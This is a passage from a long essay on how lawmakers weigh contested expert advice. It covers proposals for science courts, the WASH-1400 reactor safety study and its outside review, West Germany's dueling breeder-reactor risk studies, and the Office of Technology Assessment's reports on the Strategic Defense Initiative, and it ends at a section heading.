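Martin, who favored a test of the court, noticed a subtler problem. Scientists often have to put a number into a calculation when nobody knows the true value. Choosing that number is partly a decision about how cautious to be, and someone who sees only the result may not notice that decision. Martin proposed making the scientists identify every such assumption and show how it affected the answer. The senators who heard that 5 percent or 25 percent of the Minuteman missiles would survive needed that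 information.

The biologist Barry Commoner called the court "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science." Nelkin expected readers to ignore the qualifications in a ruling and remember only who had won. Other critics feared that scientists on the losing side would have trouble getting research funding.

The judges' report would have had no legal force, and anyone could have continued to disagree. Kantrowitz also thought the court would make scientific authorities easier to challenge. Under his rule, any scientist who told the public or officials what the facts were should be ready to take questions from expert opponents. Members of advisory committees that met in private had never had to do that. Still, Nelkin's worry was realistic, because newspapers had turned the 1971 audit of the Safeguard witnesses into a verdict on one side's honesty.

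**Advocates and judges.** The law professor Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because their rules are designed to be fair to the parties. Richard Talbott, another critic, argued that anyone who understood the subject well enough to judge it would already have firm views about it. The task force had tried to avoid this problem by taking judges from neighboring fields, who would know how to read the evidence but would have less at stake in the answer.

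Martin defended cross-examination because it makes opponents discuss the same question in the same terms. He thought a good referee could prevent the bullying of witnesses that people associate with lawyers. Decker's experience with the fusion designs supports Martin, since the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers. People with a public cause to defend might not behave that way.

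The objection that a science court would take too much time and effort is harder to answer. Field mentions a federal hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, on whether peanut butter should be 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts. It lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. Martin concluded that a full science court would be worth holding only for a few problems of great national importance, and suggested that existing agencies borrow parts of the procedure for other problems.

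**Refusal to take part.** The winning side in a dispute has little to gain from a debate and may refuse one. Mazur had no real answer to this problem. He took the winning side's reluctance as a sign that these disputes were mainly political and the science was secondary, but he still thought a ruling could matter to people who had not yet chosen a side.

A legislature is in a stronger position than Mazur or Perpich was, because it can compel witnesses to appear. It could also announce that it will treat any unanswered statement as accepted, giving the winning side a reason to turn up. But the people who decide whether to hold hearings usually belong to the winning side in a legislature.

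### Citizens as the jury

Newer versions of the science court have mostly replaced the scientist judges with ordinary people. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a jury of randomly selected citizens. Scientists would argue for two opposing policies, such as a strict and a looser lockdown during an epidemic, and question each other about their evidence. The jury would then choose between them. Its choice would be only advisory, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024).

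Pamuk agrees with Casper that nobody can usefully debate the science apart from the policy. Her main example is face masks. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, senior US health officials all told the public that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. The officials reversed their advice in April 2020, and Pamuk thinks people trusted the new advice less because they had never heard about the doubts. A science court would have brought the disagreement into the open. Letting members of advisory committees publish minority opinions, which she also proposes, would have done the same and would be far cheaper than a trial.

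Random selection makes it unlikely that the jurors will have a stake in the answer. But it gives the decision to people who can't judge the technical argument any better than most legislators can, and who may be just as impressed by a polished witness. Pamuk accepts that jurors would need to know more about science than many citizens do now. Her version also gives legislators less information than Kantrowitz's did, because a jury that picks one of two policies doesn't report which facts it believed or whether they affected its choice.

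Undark's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* (2024) describes a citizens' jury that a British genomics program organized in 2022 on whether the government should allow scientists to edit the DNA of human embryos to treat serious genetic conditions. Kantrowitz would have kept that question out of his court because it is largely a moral one.

The University of Minnesota has held several mock trials in Science Court, a course that the engineering professor Ellad Tadmor created. According to the university's *Science Court Mission*, students study a controversial subject for a semester. One team checks the facts, another argues both sides from those facts, and a citizen jury decides. One jury voted 10–5 for more federal funding for nuclear power plants, according to the university's *AEM Professor, Ellad Tadmor, Wraps up Second Year of Science Court*. Another preferred modest changes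 to the grading system over a complete overhaul, but also put together its own combination of solutions, according to the university's *It All Came Down to This*. Minnesota Daily's *UMN class Science Court set to debate S/N grading this semester* describes the first case meant to inform an actual decision, which was whether the University Student Senate should allow a form of pass-fail grading in every class.

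These trials begin with a common set of facts, while Mazur's exchange with Becker, Marino and their opponents produced only a clearer list of the claims in dispute. The students who check the facts have no careers or research money at stake. The trials may show how well citizens can decide once the facts are settled, but a legislature that hears from interested experts has to settle the facts first.

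## Reactor accident estimates: outside review and a paid counter-study

In the 1970s, experts told legislators in the United States and West Germany that a disaster at a nuclear reactor was possible but extremely unlikely. No legislator could check the calculations behind this claim, and nobody could test them against experience, because no commercial reactor of the usual kind had yet had such an accident. Representative Morris Udall pressed the US regulator to have outsiders review the work. The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, had critics do their own calculation at public expense.

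### How to estimate an accident that has never happened

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In August 1972 its chairman told Congress that it had begun a study of reactor accidents. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979), the AEC wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to develop the study, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

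The accident that mattered most was a *core melt*, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material may then escape. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one, but that record was too short to rule out even an alarmingly high risk. If every reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of melting each year, there would still be a 13 percent chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years.

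Rasmussen's team therefore broke the accident into smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough to count. An *event tree* starts with one mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could follow, depending on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building holds. A *fault tree* starts with one failure, such as the cooling not starting, and works backward to its possible causes. The analyst roughly adds the probabilities of two faults if either would be enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if both must happen. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, illustrate the second case with two open valves side by side, both of which must close to stop the flow.

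The multiplication makes the final numbers so small. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a melt that killed many people far lower.

### How quickly the range widens

Suppose an accident requires three failures, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening when it matters. The next table shows how the estimated chance of an accident changes when these assumptions change slightly.

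| Assumption | Chance of the accident |
|---|---|
| Three independent failures, each 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each failure is really three times less likely | 1 in 27,000,000 |
| Each failure is really three times more likely | 1 in 37,000 |
| Each is 1 in 100, but 1 percent of the time whatever causes the first failure causes all three | about 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who estimates a failure rate to within a factor of three has done well. But when three such estimates are multiplied, the product can be too high or too low by a factor of 27, so the highest possible answer is 729 times the lowest. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so if the three errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 7 in each direction ($3^{\sqrt{3}}$). They may well not be independent, because the same analyst may have been too optimistic about all three.

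The last row shows a *common cause failure*, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Although it happens in only 1 percent of cases, it raises the answer a hundredfold. The three original estimates then hardly matter, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

This happened seven months before the final report came out, on March 22, 1975, when someone at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally started a fire that disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The plant had broken the rules for keeping those systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves and were adding water with a pump intended for something else, but they repaired the valves in time.

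Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final report and put the chance that it would have caused a core melt at about 1 in 300. The last four valves had failed at five and a half hours because they had used up the compressed air in a tank they shared. The team treated the timing as a matter of luck, which implied a 63 percent chance that the valves would fail sooner. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

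### What legislators and the public read

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was nearly a foot thick, and few people read it in full. Most relied on its short summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. The summary put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents. It also estimated that other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

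The reactor figures included only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer, which are a large part of what people fear about radiation. A footnote explained this, and the text added that the extra cancers would be hard to detect among the normal number. Notes under the charts said the probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way.

The Reactor Safety Study said that it made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable. But listing reactors with lightning and hurricanes strongly suggests one. The NRC's announcement went further, calling the study "an objective and meaningful estimate" and saying that the risk was very low compared with other risks.

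### Udall asks for a review

Udall chaired the House committee on interior affairs, which held hearings on the study in June 1976. His subcommittee's staff published their own observations in January 1977. That March he asked the NRC to convene a group including outsiders and critics of the study to write a new summary. The NRC declined to rewrite the summary, saying it would remain the view of the people who had written the study, but agreed to an independent review. Udall accepted this and told the NRC he wanted the review to state clearly what the study "does and does not tell us about reactor safety."

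The review was very useful to a layperson. Udall could ask how far the evidence went without understanding fault trees, and he did not need the reviewers to tell him whether nuclear power was a good idea.

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the review. The other six members included Herbert Kouts, who had run safety research for the AEC and the NRC; Walter Loewenstein of the electric utilities' research institute; and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and coauthor of *Advice and Dissent*, who had publicly criticized the study.

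The review was less independent than it looked. Levine, who had managed the original study, approached Lewis about the job, redrafted the group's instructions with him and helped him draw up the list of members. A month before the group finished, one member, Robert Budnitz, started work as Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis defended keeping him, arguing that the group was balanced as a whole and that it made no sense to trust only people with no experience of the subject.

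The result supports Lewis, because the group strongly criticized Levine's study. By Goldman's reasoning, the group's mixed membership also made its agreement informative. Loewenstein and von Hippel came from opposite sides of the nuclear debate, so a criticism they both signed gave Udall better evidence than one signed by more people from only one side.

### What Lewis's group found

The group reported in September 1978, after a year of meetings. Its members thought event trees and fault trees were a sound method that the NRC should use more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated margins of error, a factor of five, were "greatly understated." They declined to give a figure of their own.

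The reviewers had found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry, and had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, both of which would make the estimate too high. The team had also handled common-cause failures badly and might have missed some kinds of accident altogether, which would make it too low, and nobody could say which errors were larger.

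The worst calculation concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion ($10^{-12}$). If instead 1 percent of single failures take the others with them, all three fail 1 time in a million ($10^{-6}$). The team had no good way to choose between these answers, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

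$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

This gives 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the two numbers would have been about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind." They thought the figure of 1 in a trillion was absurd, since rods built and maintained in the same way are bound to share some weaknesses. Readers also couldn't tell from the single answer that the two starting points were a million times apart.

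NRC staff later found a better approach to the larger question of whether a reactor would shut down when it had to. Workers testing the Kahl reactor in Germany had discovered that all the new relays in its shutdown circuit were defective, because the plastic coating on them had not cured properly. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. If monthly tests leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the chance of finding the system broken at a random moment is

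$$\frac{1}{659} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.00006$$

or 6 in 100,000. This was four or five times the study's figure for a failure to shut down. So a dreadful method had not produced a dreadful answer in this case, though a legislator would have had no way of knowing that in 1975.

Some of the group's other findings needed no reactor physics. Critics had worried about radioactive groundwater reaching rivers, and Rasmussen's team had replied that the strontium in even a small river would stay well below the legal limit. The group checked this against the study's own numbers, a support check that required only the two relevant pages and a calculator. A release of 100 curies a day into a river carrying about 32 billion liters a day comes to roughly 3 billionths of a curie per liter, ten times the limit.

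The team had also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rates were close to the observed ones. The group noticed that the cases involved simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure depended on a single part, so the chart was little evidence that the method worked for a whole reactor. Many reviewers had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities," but it never did. The group called the summary a poor description of the study, written for the public in a "generally soothing tone."

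The outside review group did not conclude that anyone had lied. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the industry on safety, had accused Rasmussen's team of dishonesty for leaving out a section on quality control. One comment had praised the omission because readers could have misused the facts "in damaging ways." The team said the section was not relevant to its task, and the review group rejected the charge. It described part of the NRC's staff as having, at worst, a "siege mentality" that made them defend calculations they should have given up. This is closer to loyalty than to deceit, but a legislator who relied on those staff would still have been misled.

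Von Hippel disagreed with the others on one point. He doubted that analysts could ever use this method to show with much confidence that a core melt was far less likely than experience had already established.

### The NRC changes its position

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable. It sent the decision to Udall and two other chairmen in Congress, promised to correct its past statements, and ordered its staff to send out the study only with the review attached. It still wanted the method to be used more, mainly to compare different kinds of accidents.

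Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, only that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Science News headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) could have left readers thinking that the regulator now considered reactors dangerous.

In February the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, discussed the decision with Udall's subcommittee. In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), he counted about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation and said the safety record supported the NRC's approach. A month later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

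If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one melt in 440 reactor-years was about 2 percent, or about 10 percent at the top of his range. The accident at Three Mile Island was therefore a good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but it did not prove it. The accident also vindicated part of the study, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and both were central to what happened. Lewis's group had complained six months earlier that the NRC was not giving these dangers enough attention.

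The study was meant to inform Congress's decision on extending the Price-Anderson Act, but the review came too late to affect it. Congress had extended the act in December 1975, two months after the final report appeared.

### West Germany pays for a second study

The SNR-300, under construction at Kalkar on the lower Rhine, was a *fast breeder*, a reactor designed to make new fuel as it runs. Some members of the Bundestag feared that building it would commit West Germany to breeders for good. In December 1978 the Bundestag let construction continue but agreed to vote again before anyone switched the reactor on. The following March it set up an inquiry commission on nuclear energy, made up of members of parliament and outside experts, to prepare for that vote.

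The commission's most useful step was to narrow the question of whether the breeder was safe. In 1980 its majority proposed that the SNR-300 should be no more dangerous than a modern, ordinary water-cooled reactor, a type parliament had already accepted. Such a comparison can be more trustworthy than either risk estimate alone, because some errors affect both estimates and cancel. But the two types of reactor were very different, because losing coolant slows the nuclear reaction in a water-cooled reactor, while in the breeder it could speed up the reaction and release a burst of energy. The designers had built the plant to withstand a burst of 370 megajoules, about the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT.

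In 1981 the research ministry paid for two risk studies, one by the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), the country's established institute for reactor safety, and one by critics led by Jochen Benecke, who formed a research group in Heidelberg for the purpose. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the commission's interim report, shows how much the two studies' results differed. It gives the description of the results by the commission's majority, which sided with GRS.

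| Question | GRS | Benecke's group |
|---|---|---|
| How often would an accident destroy the core? | Clearly less often than in a water-cooled reactor | Orders of magnitude more often than GRS said |
| Would the burst exceed 370 megajoules? | Only in extremely rare cases | Far more often than GRS said |
| What harm would follow? | No early deaths, and fewer later ones than in the worst water-cooled accident | Orders of magnitude more than GRS said |
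| Which reactor is riskier? | The water-cooled one | The breeder |

The majority thought Benecke's group had relied too much on outsiders' opinions and had misdescribed the plant. Specialists from GRS and the Karlsruhe nuclear research center, which worked on breeders, said a simple hand calculation had exposed physical inconsistencies in the group's results. They also pointed out that the group had used GRS's computer model to estimate harm to the public. With GRS's preferred inputs, the model gave an estimate close to the one GRS had reported.

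A layperson could learn the most from this last comparison. Much of the gap came from what the two sides had assumed, as with the estimates of 5 and 25 percent for the Minuteman missiles, and legislators could now ask about those assumptions one at a time. The comparison also showed a limit of the counter-study, since Benecke's group would have left out anything that GRS's model left out.

### Five dissenters and an unused reactor

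In September 1982 the majority recommended that the Bundestag allow the plant to operate, starting in stages. Five members dissented, including the chairman, Harald Schäfer.

The dissenters thought that neither GRS's study nor Benecke's had established the probabilities well enough. They pointed out that GRS had analyzed a version of the SNR-300 with safety improvements, not the one then going through licensing. Apart from earthquakes, both studies covered only technical causes and left out sabotage, war and unplanned actions by the plant's staff. The dissenters concluded that the probability of an accident was essentially unknown, so they gave more weight to how bad the worst accident could be, and they thought it would be considerably worse at the breeder.

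That was partly a disagreement about values. Imagine one reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, and another with a 1 in a million chance of killing 5,000. The second kills fewer people on average, 0.005 a year compared with 0.01, but its worst case is deadlier. Which reactor someone prefers depends on whether they care more about the average or the worst case. Better engineering data would not settle this, and elected members were entitled to decide it. The dissenters also argued that the country no longer needed the plant and that it cost too much, while the majority considered only safety.

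The commission had set up the contest badly. Benecke's group worked as a subcontractor of GRS, the institute it was supposed to challenge. GRS delivered its study in April 1982. *Bericht der Abgeordneten Gerstein und Catenhusen* (1985) gives the commission's original deadline as the end of July, but the critics needed an extension and delivered their second volume on September 13. The commission signed its report eleven days later, which left very little time to find out why two long technical studies disagreed, and much of the explanation came from GRS. Adolf Birkhofer, one of the heads of GRS, was also a member of the commission and signed with the majority, so he helped judge a dispute over his own institute's work. GRS (1983) lists him as opening its conference on the study that November.

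Lewis's group had given Udall one document, signed by people from both sides, and had told him plainly not to rely on the overall accident estimate. The Bundestag got two overall estimates, and the commission split over how to interpret them. The Bundestag learned more than Congress did about which assumptions mattered, but it still had to choose whom to believe. A mixed group like Lewis's could have helped by running each study with the other's inputs, if the commission had left time.

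The full Bundestag debated the recommendations and lifted its reservation later in 1982. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Der "Schnelle Brüter" in Kalkar* (1983) collects the papers. The builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the last permit. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost several billion marks. Because the reactor never ran, nobody found out which study was more accurate.

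## The Office of Technology Assessment and the Star Wars reports

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The research program that followed, the *Strategic Defense Initiative* (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. It looked for ways to shoot down missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. Most of the people who understood such weapons worked for the Pentagon, its contractors or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and stood to gain if Congress paid for more research. Congress had faced much the same problem with Safeguard in 1969, but now it could ask its own Office of Technology Assessment.

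Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space*, argue that Reagan decided to pursue missile defense without consulting his cabinet or having specialists in weapons or strategy review the idea. Both opposed the program, but York knew how such decisions were usually made because he had been the Pentagon's first director of defense research. Experts made their case a year after the decision, when the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) set out the technologies that a defense would need.

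### An office that answered to both parties

In the 1972 Act that created OTA, Congress asked the office for "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Congress tried to secure this by dividing control of the office. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its governing board, and the chairmanship alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for a six-year term, which was longer than any one Congress.

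Members of Congress had worried about creating a rival. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, describes one member who objected to the word "policymaking" in the bill, and industry critics who called the idea "technology harassment." The sponsors answered that OTA would only supply information. It would also take requests only from committees, while any member could send requests to the Library of Congress. Much of OTA's later caution therefore came from promises its sponsors made before it existed.

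An evenly split board did not win everyone's trust at once. In 1977 Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from it, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. Both complaints appear in Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that is also one of the fullest accounts of how the office worked. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* gives the official version. A full study took one to two years, cost about $500,000 and went roughly as follows:

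1. A committee chairman asked for the study, usually together with the senior member from the other party. This made it harder for one party to use OTA as a weapon, or for the staff to pursue their own enthusiasms.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. With six votes on each side, neither party could approve a study alone.
3. OTA set up an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of opposing interests. This kept the staff from hearing only one side's experts. OTA did not ask the panel to agree, so a forceful majority could not bury an objection.
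4. OTA's staff wrote the report, with help from contractors. Panelists criticized it but did not control the text. The Academy's committee on lead had lacked this protection when scientists from DuPont and Ethyl helped write its report.
5. Outsiders reviewed the draft, sometimes as many as 100 of them, including the government agencies concerned. They could catch the staff's own mistakes and prejudices. The staff chose which criticisms to accept, but had to send the director a memo listing the main ones with their replies.
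6. The board read the report and the memo and authorized release. Every member of Congress got a summary, and the public could read the whole report, so a chairman who disliked the answer could not easily keep it quiet.
7. The report laid out options and their likely consequences without recommending one. This kept the staff from passing off their own values as technical findings.

The last rule came from experience. Former OTA assistant director Peter Blair recalls in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that the office came to see this as a mistake.

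Some of these protections were weaker than they look. Warner reports that OTA's staff often suggested a study to a committee, which then "requested" it. The board usually approved proposals by acclamation, in meetings that averaged less than an hour, because aides had settled any disagreements beforehand. Although the board was evenly split between the parties, Democrats chaired every House committee until 1995, so they had more say than Republicans over which questions OTA took up.

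### Why neutrality paid

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that neutrality was OTA's strategy for survival. A president's adviser has one boss, and may do well by supporting whatever that boss wants. OTA had to satisfy Democrats and Republicans, senators and representatives, and competing committees, and any of them might have more power after the next election. Taking a side would have pleased some of them for a while and given the others a reason to cut OTA's budget.

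This is useful to lay legislators because they can decide how many people an analyst has to keep happy, and which ones, even though they cannot see whether the analyst is fair-minded. But the strategy rewards advice that both parties find acceptable, which may not be accurate. When one party has committed itself to a false claim, analysts who want their office to survive have a reason to soften their findings.

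OTA's reputation fits the theory. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, worked hard to keep it out of controversy. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) reports that by 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. Star Wars tested this strategy because a popular president had promised something many physicists thought impossible.

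### Carter's background paper

In the spring of 1983, OTA expected Congress to ask about missile defense, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, to look at weapons in space. The contract cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without the board's approval. Carter was to write a background paper, which needed neither an advisory panel nor the board's consent. While he was working on it, Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, asked OTA to publish the result before a hearing in April 1984.

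*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) concentrated on attempts to hit missiles in the *boost phase*, while their engines are still burning. This is the best time to hit them, because one missile may carry ten warheads that have not yet separated, and its exhaust is so hot that a decoy would be hard to make. But the boost phase lasted only about five minutes for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile of its type, and three for the American MX. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that engineers could build a missile about the size of the MX that burned out in less than one minute, if its payload were 25 percent smaller.

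A rough calculation shows how burn time affects the number of lasers a defense needs. Suppose the Soviet Union launches all of its roughly 1,400 land-based missiles together, and a laser in orbit can destroy one every two seconds while they burn. If they burn for five minutes, each laser destroys 150 missiles, so ten lasers are enough. If they burn for only 50 seconds, each laser destroys 25, and the defense needs 56. Satellites keep moving, and if only one in ten is within range at any moment, the totals rise to 100 and 560 lasers. The faster burn reduces each missile's load by a quarter, but it forces the defender to put more than five times as many lasers into space.

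Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too unlikely for the public to count on or for the government to plan around. He added that informed people in the defense technical community appeared to agree. He did not dismiss defenses with more modest aims, such as protecting some missile silos. Their value depended on what the government wanted them for, which he found the administration had never made clear. He also warned that nobody had yet built any of the proposed beam weapons to the required standard, even in a laboratory, and that it would be harder still to combine them into a system that the Soviet Union could not defeat more cheaply than the United States could build it.

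### The Pentagon asks OTA to withdraw the paper

On June 4 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions." He had critiques from the SDI program's study team and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz had sent another critique to a senator. Any member of Congress could see that the study team was defending its own program, though few could have judged whether the critics were right about lasers.

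Gibbons asked three outsiders to read the paper and the Defense Department's critiques. Charles Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, Glenn Kent was a retired Air Force general, and William Perry had run research at the Pentagon. All three advised Gibbons not to withdraw the paper.

The three reviewers were well qualified, but their review was a poor check. Warner complained that none of them sympathized with strategic defense, though his evidence concerned only Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. He missed a better objection: Carter had thanked Kent in the paper for his help. Perry also became chairman of OTA's advisory council, according to an OTA annual report. Gibbons, whose office was under attack, had picked the reviewers himself, and they gave him their verdicts by telephone. Udall had received much more from Lewis's review of the reactor study, a written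 report signed by people on both sides. OTA's board could have asked for a similar report, in which reviewers from both sides marked which errors on the Pentagon's list were real and which would change Carter's conclusion.

The background paper had also acquired more authority than it deserved. Gibbons read long passages from it at the April hearing, and many people took it for OTA's official position. By Warner's account, former congressman John Anderson cited it to argue that no type of strategic defense could work. Carter had not made that claim, as his second conclusion showed.

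Some senators were angrier about secrecy. Carter had seen classified studies but thought he could describe the subject fully without them because the physics was well known. Warner said that an Army official had told Carter and his OTA supervisor, Peter Sharfman, that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office, and that they had published it without asking either for clearance. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator on OTA's own board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. The FBI said it would need a request from the board or from one of the agencies involved. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make a request because it would have had to identify the secrets in public.

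Warner proposed that the board approve everything OTA published and that OTA, like GAO, print the comments of any agency whose information it had used. Both were good ideas. Printing the Pentagon's answers next to Carter's claims could have shown readers which claims the Pentagon did not dispute. Warner also wanted to let advisory panels veto reports they considered biased or inaccurate. That would have been a mistake, because a few contractors on a panel might have stopped a study of their own program.

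### The full assessments

The board had ordered a full study of missile defense in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, and OTA published the study in 1985. Its advisory panel included Carter and his critic Frederick Seitz, along with people from the weapons laboratories and industry. Warner thought opponents of SDI still outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one. He also pointed out that the project's manager, Thomas Karas, had recently written a book concluding that space lasers would not protect anyone from nuclear war.

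SDI was then too new to have a definite design, which limited what OTA could check. Late in 1985 Congress used a spending law to order another study of whether the system was feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself, and whether anyone could write the software. The software question was shrewd, because even the most impressive laser would be useless if the computers controlling it failed.

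The panel for this study had 18 members, including executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, senior people from the weapons laboratories, and Gerold Yonas, who had been SDI's chief scientist. The opponents included Richard Garwin, a veteran of the Safeguard debate, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had quit a paid SDI advisory panel because he believed nobody could ever trust the software. The program's chief scientist at the time attended as an observer. Karas again directed the work.

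The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that, on optimistic assumptions, the government might be able to deploy a first system between 1995 and 2000. The system would use small rockets in orbit and larger ones on the ground, and might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads in a Soviet attack. It would need improving soon after deployment just to keep up with Soviet missiles. *SDI* also found that neither the SDI office nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if the Soviet Union put a similar defense into space. Each side's weapons could then attack the other's satellites, and whoever fired first might gain a large advantage.

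### The program's best reply

SDI officials answered that the share of warheads destroyed was the wrong measure. They planned to give up some targets to save others, which they called *adaptive preferential defense*. OTA printed an example in which 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

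If it fires them at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of getting through. A target facing one warhead survives half the time, and a target facing three survives one time in eight:

$$500 \times 0.5 + 500 \times 0.5^3 \approx 313$$

If instead the defense first protects the targets that face only one warhead, it saves all 500 of them and has 500 interceptors left. Those can save another 166 targets at three interceptors each. In total, the defense saves 666 targets, more than twice as many, with the same number of interceptors and the same number of warheads destroyed.

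The officials were right about this, and a senator who looked only at the percentage of warheads destroyed would have underrated the system. But the plan works only if the defense can tell warheads from decoys, and OTA pointed out that the technology for doing so was unproven. If every warhead travels with one identical-looking decoy, the defense in the example needs two interceptors for each of the easier targets and saves 500. With nine decoys per warhead, it saves 100. As with the 1969 missile estimates, both sides could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about an assumption, and senators could now see that they needed to ask whether the defense could tell warheads from decoys.

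### What OTA found about the software

The computers would have had to combine reports from many satellites, choose targets and order weapons to fire, all within minutes. OTA's staff compared the missile defense system with other large systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, which became highly dependable only after extensive use exposed its faults and engineers fixed them. A missile defense could not improve in this way, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war.

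Tests would help, but nobody could stage a realistic attack by thousands of warheads. Even if someone could, it would take dozens of successes in a row to show that the system was reliable, as with the Soviet missiles in the 1969 debate. OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability" of a catastrophic failure in the first real battle, by which it meant a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

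The SDI office replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It added that the armed forces had fielded Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without testing either as a complete system. This was a fair point, but the comparison with Minuteman is flawed because if one missile fails, the others can still fly. A mistake in shared software could disable the whole defense at once, like the common cause failures that Rasmussen's team had underestimated.

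OTA delivered its findings to Congress in secret in August 1987, and the public first learned of them from newspapers the following April. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* said that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. Gibbons and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, then wrote a joint letter to the Washington Post explaining that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. The Heritage Foundation paper *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) took this to mean that the chance of failure was "remote."

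Both versions were wrong, and a layperson could have found this out from the sentence in the report that defined a significant probability as one "large enough to take seriously." That could easily describe a 20 percent chance. OTA was also partly to blame, because it would have left less room for either mistake if it had given a range or stated outright that nobody could give one.

### Three missing chapters

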